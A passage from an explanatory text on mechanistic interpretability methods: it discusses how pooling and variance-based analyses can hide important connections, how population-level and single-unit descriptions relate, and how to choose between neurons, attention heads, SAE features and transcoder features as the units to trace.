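Cancellation can also happen within a single connection. A language model applies the same components at every token, so one connection makes a separate contribution at each position in the text. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding these contributions up. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the name of the indirect object. They scored every connection by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of its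 contribution to the output. They then ranked the connections once by adding the absolute values of the scores, so that nothing could cancel, and once by adding the signed scores across positions before taking absolute values.

Of the connections in the top 1% of one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the top 1% of the other. Some disagreement would occur by chance, so Haklay and colleagues also compared rankings the same method produced from different subsets of the data, where 3.9% were missing. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%. In this task, pooling therefore keeps most of the leading connections but loses about one in six of the top 1%. These figures come from one small model and one task, and the scores used for ranking are estimates.

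Pooling loses less information after tracing than before it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in image-generating models, builds graphs with around 10,000 nodes because each feature appears once for every position at which it acts. These graphs are too large to read, so the method sums each feature's contributions across positions after the graph is complete. If it summed them first, a feature whose contributions cancelled would never enter the graph. Summing later still makes a feature's connection look weak if the feature helps at one position and hurts at another.

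Anyone who has the separate contributions can check how much they cancel by dividing the absolute value of their sum by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely, as +2 and −2 do. When the ratio is low, the total is a poor measure of the strength of the connections behind it.

### Connections that act rarely

An average can hide a strong connection even when positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Suppose connection P contributes 10 on one input in a hundred and nothing on the rest, while connection Q contributes 0.2 on every input. P's average is 0.1 and Q's is 0.2, so a ranking by average puts Q first. But on the inputs where P acts, it contributes 50 times as much as Q. If one of those inputs is an unusual request to a chatbot, an analyst who uses the ranking to explain the model's answer will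 pick the wrong connection.

Haklay and colleagues also found that, when scores are summed across positions, a connection that matters a great deal at one token can rank below one that matters slightly at many. They ranked connections by summed absolute scores and again by each connection's highest score at any position. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control. They note that Kramár and colleagues had already found that effects can cancel when researchers pool over examples, so neither kind of pooling can be assumed safe.

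They then searched for circuits position by position, on the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. These circuits were about as faithful as the pooled ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a pooled circuit has to include each of its connections at every position. But this requirement also means that a pooled circuit presents connections as part of the mechanism at positions where they do nothing.

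If connections are ranked by their maximum contribution rather than their average, a single bad estimate can put a useless connection at the top of the list. An analyst can instead look at the whole distribution of a connection's contributions and read the inputs on which the contribution is largest.

### Features with little variance

Many population methods, especially PCA, treat variance as a measure of importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which this assumption fails.

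In the simplest of these, a small multilayer network received a list of binary values and had to classify two features of it. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned to classify both perfectly, including on inputs outside the training set. Both outputs were linear classifications of activity in the same last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activity, and the hard one only about 5%.

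The first few principal components therefore separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. RSA was even more misleading. With RSA, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks that were trained on easier tasks with the same inputs and could not do the hard tasks at all.

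The gap has two main causes. First, networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. Training the hard feature first narrows the gap. Second, a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear transformation turns into one another, so its variance spreads over more dimensions and differs from network to network. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and in the convolutional networks used for images.

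Recording single units does not solve the problem. In the same experiment, more units carried the easy feature than the hard one, and the easy feature usually explained more of the activity even in units that carried the hard one. An analyst who labelled each unit by what it mostly responded to would miss the units behind half of the network's behaviour.

A two-unit example shows why the connections can succeed where the recordings fail. Let the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ each be +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and let the units' activity be

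$$u_1 = 3e + h, \qquad u_2 = 3e - h$$

The easy feature explains 90% of each unit's variance, so both look like units for the easy feature. If the easy output is $(u_1+u_2)/6$ and the hard output is $(u_1-u_2)/2$, they equal $e$ and $h$ exactly. The hard output has weights of +1/2 and −1/2, so it depends on the difference between the two units, in which the easy feature cancels. Ablating unit 1 leaves the sign of the easy output correct for every input but reduces the hard output to chance, so the unit is essential for the hard feature even though the easy feature explains most of its variance.

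Here the analyst knows that there is a hard output and can start from it, but nobody has labelled the features inside a large model in advance. Lampinen and colleagues point out that causal experiments don't solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features that PCA, regression or clustering has already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others and make it look like the only mechanism. Ignoring variance altogether would not work either. In the two-task network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on the output, so an analysis that weighted every dimension equally would consist mostly of noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, since any behaviour that the known features cannot explain shows that something is missing.

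The most extreme example Lampinen and colleagues give of a mismatch between activity and computation is homomorphic encryption, a way of encrypting data so that a computer can work on it without decrypting it. Decrypting the value produced at any step gives the result that the ordinary calculation would have had at that step. The encrypted values themselves contain no readable trace of the quantities involved, even though the computation is systematic and correct. The computer's operator does know which operations it carries out, so the structure of such a computation is easier to obtain than its content. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. The example proves that a system's activity can have no readable relation to what it computes, but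 it doesn't make this likely in a language model.

### Different circuits with the same dynamics

In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another, so activity changes over time even when the input stays constant. Neuroscientists often describe such a network with a few collective variables, each a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, and call the result low-dimensional dynamics. *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks* (Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner, 2026) examined what these dynamics reveal about the network's wiring.

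*A dynamical system perspective on the mean-field limit* (Pezon and Gerstner, 2025) describes how to construct network models of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real nerve cells do. Each neuron gets a random location in an abstract space, and the weight between two neurons depends on their locations. For the cells that track which way a mouse's head is pointing, for example, the space is a ring, and each cell's location is its preferred direction.

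Pezon and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. A circuit's structure still constrains both its dynamics and how its neurons' response preferences are distributed across the population. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary on the work, notes that this distribution can range from ordered to fully random in models with low-dimensional dynamics.

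A four-neuron network without spikes is enough to show the principle. Let the activity $x_i$ of each neuron follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{4} W_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac14\, m_i n_j$$

Here $n_j$ sets how strongly neuron $j$ sends and $m_i$ how strongly neuron $i$ receives. Define the collective variable $\kappa = \tfrac14\sum_j n_j x_j$. Multiplying each neuron's equation by $n_i/4$ and adding them up gives

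$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = (\rho - 1)\,\kappa, \qquad \rho = \tfrac14\sum_i m_i n_i$$

The wiring affects $\kappa$ only through the single number $\rho$. If $\rho = 1$, $\kappa$ never changes, and the network works as a memory that holds whatever value it starts with. Three quite different circuits have $\rho = 1$:

| Circuit | $m$ | $n$ | Activity while holding $\kappa = 1$ | After silencing neuron 2 |
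|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron excites every neuron | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Memory fades |
| Two pairs, each exciting itself and inhibiting the other | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Memory fades |
| Neuron 1 excites every neuron, and the others send nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Memory persists |

The collective variable behaves identically in all three circuits until someone silences a neuron. Recording individual neurons distinguishes the second circuit from the others, because half of its neurons have negative activity. The first and third still look the same, because all the neurons in both settle at 1, and telling them apart requires examining the connections or silencing a neuron. Single-neuron properties narrow down the possible circuits but may not identify a unique one.

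Pezon (2024), a conference abstract with the same title as the published study, described a method for recovering circuit structure from similarities between single neurons' activity. It applied the method to artificial data, where the true circuit was known. The published study is more cautious and offers criteria for comparing candidate models with recordings. Someone with an artificial network can read its weights directly and needs neither the method nor the criteria, but a researcher who infers the wiring from activity alone faces the same ambiguity.

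### The case for the population level

The memory network also shows why collective descriptions are useful. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but if they have the form above, one number determines how long the memory lasts. A list of all the weights would make it harder to see why. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied a richer version in which the connectivity is the sum of a random part and a small structured part. They inferred the network's collective dynamics from the geometry of its connectivity, without following any individual neuron.

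Some circuit structure shows up in the collective activity of units but not in recordings of individual units. Suppose each of 100 units is +1 or −1 with equal probability at every moment. In one network, each unit has its own independent source of input, and in another, all 100 share one source. Recording one unit at a time would not distinguish the networks, but the sum over all units has a variance of 100 in the first and 10,000 in the second. Tracing the units' inputs would also reveal the difference.

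Information, too, can exist in a population without existing in any of its members. Let $v$ be the quantity of interest and $s$ an unrelated quantity, each +1 or −1 at random. If one unit's activity is $s$ and another's is $v \times s$, neither unit alone carries any information about $v$, but their product is exactly $v$. Something similar occurs in real brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Rigotti and colleagues could still decode a task variable after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. An analyst who looked only for selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest.

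Studies of artificial networks have also cast doubt on the value of selectivity. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews this and related studies, some of which linked strong selectivity to worse performance. She suggests that neuroscience emphasised the tuning of single cells partly because researchers could once record only one cell at a time. However, Bau and colleagues, in a 2020 study mentioned by Hu and colleagues, found units with a clear meaning and changed a model's behaviour by manipulating them.

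These findings are a strong argument against explaining a network by listing what its units respond to, but a much weaker one against tracing its connections, because selectivity is a property of activity. A later neuron that uses information spread over a thousand units still receives it through a thousand individual weights. Rigotti's result should also be read with the same caution as any probe result, since the brain may not use the information a decoder can read.

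In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the broadest argument against starting from units. They compare language models with the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that compressing a model by this factor of about a billion must discard the unusual cases in which models are most likely to go wrong. They also cite a DeepMind team that needed months to find the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

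As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. They say it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Because the method changes the model and observes the result, it provides causal evidence that a probe or a similarity score does not, and it doesn't require tracing individual units. This may well be enough for someone who wants to make a model more honest.

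Hendrycks and Hiscott's other arguments are less decisive. The compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but explaining one behaviour does not require summarising the rest of the model. Unusual cases are no easier for population methods, since averaging hides a connection that acts on one input in a hundred. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that the organisation between components matters more than the components. This may be true, but in a network that organisation consists largely of connections. A behaviour can also survive the loss of a layer because another pathway produces it, in which case both pathways are real and an analyst would want to know about each.

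In some systems, the population-level and single-unit descriptions predict each other. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, give the example of the fly's navigation system, where the geometry of the neurons' collective activity mirrors their physical arrangement in the brain. In networks whose units have mixed and irregular responses, they consider it challenging to find the connections that correspond to a collective pattern, but necessary for testing theories of the computation causally.

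### Choosing a level

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis. Finding an interpretable neuron or a tidy geometric pattern does not show that neurons or geometry organise the behaviour. They recommend testing each proposed level against evidence from the levels next to it. An analyst who has found a selective unit can check whether the rest of the population still supports the computation without it, and one who has found a population pattern can check whether a few units are enough to produce it.

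The question itself usually suggests where to begin:

| Question | Starting level | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this layer contain the information? | Population | A probe tested on new inputs |
| Do two networks arrange inputs in the same way? | Population | RSA or CKA |
| How does the network's overall state change over time? | Population | Collective variables |
| Does the behaviour depend on this layer? | Population | Ablation of the layer |
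| Which units drive this unit? | Connections | Weights, then ablation |
| What happens if someone removes or edits this unit? | Connections | Ablation of the unit, with its effects on later units |
| Why did the model give this output on this unusual input? | Connections | Contributions on that input alone |

Some questions about how a circuit is organised can be answered without analysing single units. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on a part of the mouse's motor cortex that plans movements. While the animal waits to respond, neurons in both hemispheres predict the coming movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, both might hold copies of it, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its population activity was displaced but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had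 not recovered by the end of the waiting period. They concluded, without tracing connections between neurons, that either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. To find out which neurons carry the restoring signal, they would have had to study individual neurons.

Several results should lead an analyst to examine a population's connections. One is a small total made up of large contributions that cancel, which the ratio of sums reveals. Another is an average effect that comes almost entirely from a few inputs. A third is two networks that have nearly the same RSA table, or a CKA close to 1, but respond differently when what seems to be the same component is ablated, as in the rotation example. A fourth is a behaviour that survives the removal of every feature found so far, because the missing feature may have too little variance for PCA to detect. In that case, it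 makes sense to start at the unexplained output and work backwards through its connections.

After a probe succeeds, the analyst should test whether the network uses the decoded information before tracing it. One way is to remove the information from the layer and see whether later activity or the output changes as expected. If nothing changes, the network may not use the information at that layer, and there is little reason to trace it from there.

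Other results are reasons to return to population-level analysis. If ablating the most selective units barely affects the behaviour and a decoder can still read the relevant variable from the remaining units, the explanation probably lies in their joint activity. The same is true if removing two units together has an effect very different from the sum of their separate effects, because a list of single-unit effects then describes neither unit properly. If a circuit keeps growing without becoming much more faithful, that is also a sign that single units are the wrong components to analyse.

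Instability across models or training runs is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's specific components changed with training or model size while the overall algorithm remained much the same. The algorithm is then the better level for understanding how models of this kind solve the task, because the particular neurons are details of one implementation. Someone who has to edit or repair one particular model, however, needs to study those neurons.

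Before changing the level of analysis, it helps to repeat the measurement with a different method. Hu and colleagues stress that every result depends partly on the method, and that an intervention affects more than its target. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its large effect did not show that the region was indispensable. In an artificial network, an analyst can compare zero ablation with mean ablation, or score the behaviour in a second way. If the apparent need for a new level then disappears, it was a product of the original measurement.

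The procedure requires only accounts precise enough to make different predictions, not an analysis at every possible level. In the memory network, one account is that all four neurons perform the task together, and another is that neuron 1 performs it alone. Both predict the same recordings, but they predict different results when neuron 2 is ablated, so that one experiment distinguishes between them.

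## Choosing the unit to trace

Tracing connections requires choosing which units to connect. The obvious unit in a language model is the single MLP neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have also tried whole attention heads and features that an additional trained component extracts from a layer's activity. The choice affects how many units a circuit needs, how easy the circuit is to read and how closely it describes the original network.

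### Why a neuron can be the wrong unit

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. To check whether it detects something all three share, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common property. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic.

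Superposition, or packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, explains how polysemantic neurons can arise. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls it perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting the neurons of language models. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but the network needs three features: cat faces, car fronts and bicycles. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

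$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activity $h$ is the sum of the directions $d_i$ of the features present, and a later unit reads feature $i$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i\cdot h)$. The dot product of any two different directions is −½, so when only one feature is present, the other two have negative dot products with $h$, which ReLU turns into zero.

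| Features present | $h$ | Cat reading | Car reading | Bicycle reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered perfectly. Two features present together weaken each other, and all three together cancel completely. This unwanted influence between features is called interference, and it matters little if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each occurs in half of inputs, 57% do.

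A neuron whose input direction, (0.5, 0.87), lies halfway between cat and car would have an activation of 0.5 for a cat alone, 0.5 for a car alone and 0 for a bicycle. This neuron is polysemantic, and nobody could tell from its activation whether it had responded to a cat or a car. PCA would not help either, because it can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions.

However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. In the rotation example of the previous section, each rotated unit responded to both inputs even though there were enough units to give each input its own. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) also consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful.

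### Neurons and attention heads

MLP neurons cost nothing to obtain, and they belong to the original network. Their main drawback is polysemanticity, though some of it comes from treating a neuron as one unit when it should count as two. Many current models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

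$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

The activation $a_i$ can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show that inputs in roughly perpendicular directions produce the large positive and large negative activations. The two signs also add opposite vectors to the stream, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. For example, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B whose negative activations occur on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive activations occur, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to".

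Attention heads are also part of the network, so they need no extra work to obtain. Any account of how information moves between tokens must include them, but they are coarse units. The activations inside a head have no fixed axes, since rotating the output of $W_V$ and adjusting $W_O$ to match leaves the head's contribution unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues report that heads are polysemantic, that attention patterns can mislead, and that a single feature may be spread over several heads. It is not obvious how to separate such a feature with the add-ons researchers use for MLP layers.

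### Sparse autoencoder features

If a layer contains more features than dimensions, an analyst can try to recover a longer list of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a layer's activity over many texts. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites the activity $a$ as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by its own activation $x_i$. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, writes the result as

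$$a = \sum_i x_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features fail to reproduce. In the three-feature example, a dictionary with the right directions reproduces any single feature exactly. But if it uses the readings in the table, it reproduces only half of $h$ when a cat and a car are both present, and $\varepsilon$ is the other half, (0.25, 0.43).

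In large models the error has been substantial. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Analysts can include $\varepsilon$ in a circuit as an extra "error node" so that the sums are complete, but this node contributes to the output without having a meaning. A linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activity, so the error is not just noise.

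A small reconstruction error does not guarantee good features. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S. A larger dictionary may divide it into separate features for names, verbs and plural nouns that begin with S, which is called feature splitting. Or it may gain a feature for the word "snake" that also encodes the first letter, so that the general feature does not activate on "snake", which is called feature absorption. A trace from the general feature to a unit that helps the model spell would then have an unexplained gap at "snake".

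Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, since it may just show a concept in finer detail. Absorption is worse for tracing because a feature's label no longer matches the inputs on which it is active. The features an SAE learns also depend on the text it is trained on. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on chats have good features for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually lack.

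SAE features are also computationally demanding. A dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the largest models may need tens or hundreds of millions of features. The features also describe a layer's activity rather than the mechanism that produces it, so connecting one feature to another takes further analysis. Parameter components, which divide up a network's weights instead of its activity, are one attempt to avoid this problem.

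### Transcoder features

A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few of its many features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders for circuit analysis because an SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, which makes its path through the next MLP layer hard to follow. Each transcoder feature has one input direction and one output direction, as a neuron does, so an analyst can calculate connections between features that hold for every input.

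*Sparse Transformer* tested a transcoder and an SAE on a model in which the MLP's output is, by design, the sum of the vectors of a few active neurons, so the true vectors were known. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its features were on average 52.6% more similar to the true vectors. This favours transcoders for tracing computation, but only in a model whose neurons are already the right units.

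A transcoder can also predict a layer's output well while computing it differently from the layer. The risk is greater with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can add to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes a known logical function, these transcoders could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The resulting circuit matched the model's behaviour but left out its intermediate steps.

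| Unit | Cost | What it leaves unexplained | Part of the original network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | None | Unrelated meanings of one neuron | Yes |
| Attention head | None | Several roles in one head; features spread over heads | Yes |
| SAE feature | Training a dictionary for each layer | Reconstruction error; split or absorbed features; how the MLP transforms them | No |
| Transcoder feature | Training an imitation of each MLP layer | Error in the imitation; split or absorbed features; whether the layer works the same way | No |

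### Privileged bases

A layer has what Arora and colleagues call a privileged basis when its architecture makes features more likely to line up with particular axes. This happens because the architecture applies an operation whose effect would change if the axes were rotated.

The nonlinearity applied to an MLP layer's hidden activations has a different effect along different axes. For example, if two ReLU units receive the sums 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives the original (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

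The layer then multiplies its hidden activations by the output matrix, or down-projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on the separate coordinates of this output, so rotating them along with the rest of the stream does not change the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore does not favour features that align with a single output coordinate over features spread across many.

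In Llama 3.1 8B, each of an MLP layer's 4,096 output coordinates is the sum of contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Treating a coordinate as a single unit has the same drawback as a bulk map of the brain, because neither separates the contributions of individual neurons.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, because there are more features than neurons.

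### A comparison on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested how much the choice of basis matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using the four subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. One task uses simple sentences. The other three add a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject.

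The candidate units were MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and features from SAEs trained on the last three. For each task, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. For each kind of unit, they kept the highest-scoring ones, mean-ablated the others of that kind, and measured faithfulness and completeness for circuits of increasing size.

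Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1 and completeness close to 0. The same neuron at two tokens counts twice, so these circuits used at most about 200 of the model's 459,000 MLP neurons. So few may be enough because a small number of neurons had very high scores. The scores of MLP outputs varied less, so a circuit needed many more of them to have the same effect.

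The comparison with SAEs was closer. When Arora and colleagues scored units by integrated gradients, a common attribution method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, a faster method that needs only one backward pass. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes, so some of their faithfulness could come from nodes with no meaning. With integrated gradients on two Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits again came close to SAE circuits, and quadrupling the size of the SAE dictionary made little difference.

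This is strong evidence that earlier work underrated neurons by using MLP outputs as the comparison, but it comes from a narrow behaviour. The model only has to choose between two forms of a verb based on whether one noun is singular or plural. A task that depends on a rare or very specific concept could need features that no single neuron represents. Arora and colleagues also traced neurons for a harder question about state capitals, but did not repeat the comparison of bases on it. When they tested neuron circuits, they ablated only neurons and left the attention heads working, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

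A small circuit can also be hard to understand. The automatic description of the layer-19 neuron's positive side mentions only the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), which doesn't suggest plural subjects. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What learned features add

Some evidence also favours learned features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE features do much better than neurons in automated interpretability tests, even when the comparison includes only the most active neurons in a layer. In these tests, a language model describes a unit from examples, then uses the description to predict when the unit will be active on new text. The tests measure how easy a unit is to describe, while Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour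 needs, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller differences between SAE features and neurons on a broader set of tests. When probes were trained on just a few units in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.879 for SAE features and 0.876 for neurons. However, the same test on a model with random weights gave 0.837, so the test separates good units from bad ones only weakly. Neurons did better on absorption, scoring zero against about 0.1 for SAE features (lower is better).

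Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the original neurons, and suggested that these features might be artifacts of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 public transcoders and defined a "neuron feature" as a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Two thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, neuron features make up 6% of the transcoder's features but 58% of feature activations. In the largest, the figures are 37% and 83%. Most of a transcoder's features can therefore lack a counterpart even though most of the features active on a given text have one. Neuron features are rare in early layers.

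One way to test which features reflect a layer's own computation is to make a small change to the layer's input and compare the resulting change in its output with the change a transcoder predicts. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. Because the other features approximate the layer so poorly, they are an unreliable basis for predicting how one unit affects another.

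The features a transcoder learns also depend on its random starting values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in these values, even dictionaries of a million features shared just 22,000. That is about the number of neurons in the layer, counting each neuron's two signs separately. But only around half of the shared features were neuron features, so some of the structure transcoders find beyond single neurons is reproducible.

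Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each phrase appeared where its chosen unit was most active. It did for 75.6% of phrases with learned features and for almost none with neurons. In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in one layer to translate the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons had a much clearer meaning. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder when moderately active.

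Neurons are the better unit to trace for at least one harder task, addition. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features in public transcoders that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a few dozen neurons per layer could replace the whole MLP. Using neurons requires no extra training, but in Gemma 3 4B the selected neurons reproduced the layers badly on their own. After a linear correction to the output was trained, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than they were with transcoders, although the transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately.

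These results come from models of 1 to 27 billion parameters that have not been trained as chatbots. Shabalin and Piotrowski are themselves unsure whether the original model uses the extra features for phrases and colours.

### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports starting with MLP neurons before the down-projection, treating positive and negative activations as separate units, and adding attention heads wherever information moves between tokens. Neurons are the better default because they are part of the model and have no reconstruction error. The case for them is strongest in later layers and for behaviours that depend on common distinctions, such as singular and plural.

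Transcoder features are worth the extra work if the relevant neurons have mixed meanings, if the concept is as specific as a particular phrase, or if the important steps occur in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. SAE features suit questions about what the residual stream contains, since its individual coordinates are not meaningful units. The texts used to train the SAE should include the behaviour in question.

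The first sign that neurons were the wrong unit is often that a neuron's label fits its strongest activations but not its activations on the task. Another sign is that several neurons with mixed meanings are always active together, and only their combination matches the concept, as with "red". The analyst can then look for a learned feature that combines these neurons and check whether using it makes the circuit easier to read without making it less faithful.

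A large contribution from error nodes means that much of the mechanism is outside the dictionary of learned features. If a general feature doesn't activate on some examples that fit its label, a narrower feature has probably absorbed them. A feature that disappears when the dictionary is retrained from different starting values may reflect the training run rather than the model. If a transcoder circuit goes straight from input to answer in a task that seems to need an intermediate step, the analyst should look for that step among the original neurons by ablating them.

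## Reading a unit's connections from the weights

The most direct way to find what drives a unit is to look at its incoming weights. This requires no input text or images, and the result applies to every input because the weights stay fixed after training. The method works well between neighbouring layers of an image network but is harder to use in a transformer, where almost every neuron has some connection to every neuron in a later layer.

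### Neighbouring layers of an image network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights between two layers form an array indexed by the earlier neuron, the later neuron, and the horizontal and vertical distance between them. For any two neurons, the weights are a small grid of numbers that a researcher can display as a picture. Olah and colleagues display the five-by-five grids between early and full curve detectors this way in their 2020 essay. When the two detectors have slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two align better. The whole pattern also rotates with the orientation that each full detector detects.

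Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Visualizing Weights*. They point out that researchers had rarely studied an artificial network's weights beyond the first layer, even though they had access to all of them. First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. In later layers, a grid of weights means little without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to.

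Voss and colleagues pair each neuron with a feature visualisation, an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They compare these images to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse engineering a compiled program. The same technique can show what all the weights at one position detect together. For one car detector, it produces windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. It fails when the weights at a position detect several unrelated things, as they may in a polysemantic neuron.

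Each neuron also has too many inputs to display. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights, and say they do not know how much of the explanation depends on the many small ones. Another option is to compress the weights into a few factors. For example, six neurons that detect fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other can largely be understood through two factors, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. But like other population-level summaries, a factor can combine neurons with opposite roles, and it no longer lines up with the individual neurons on which the nonlinearity acts.

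### Following weights across a layer in between

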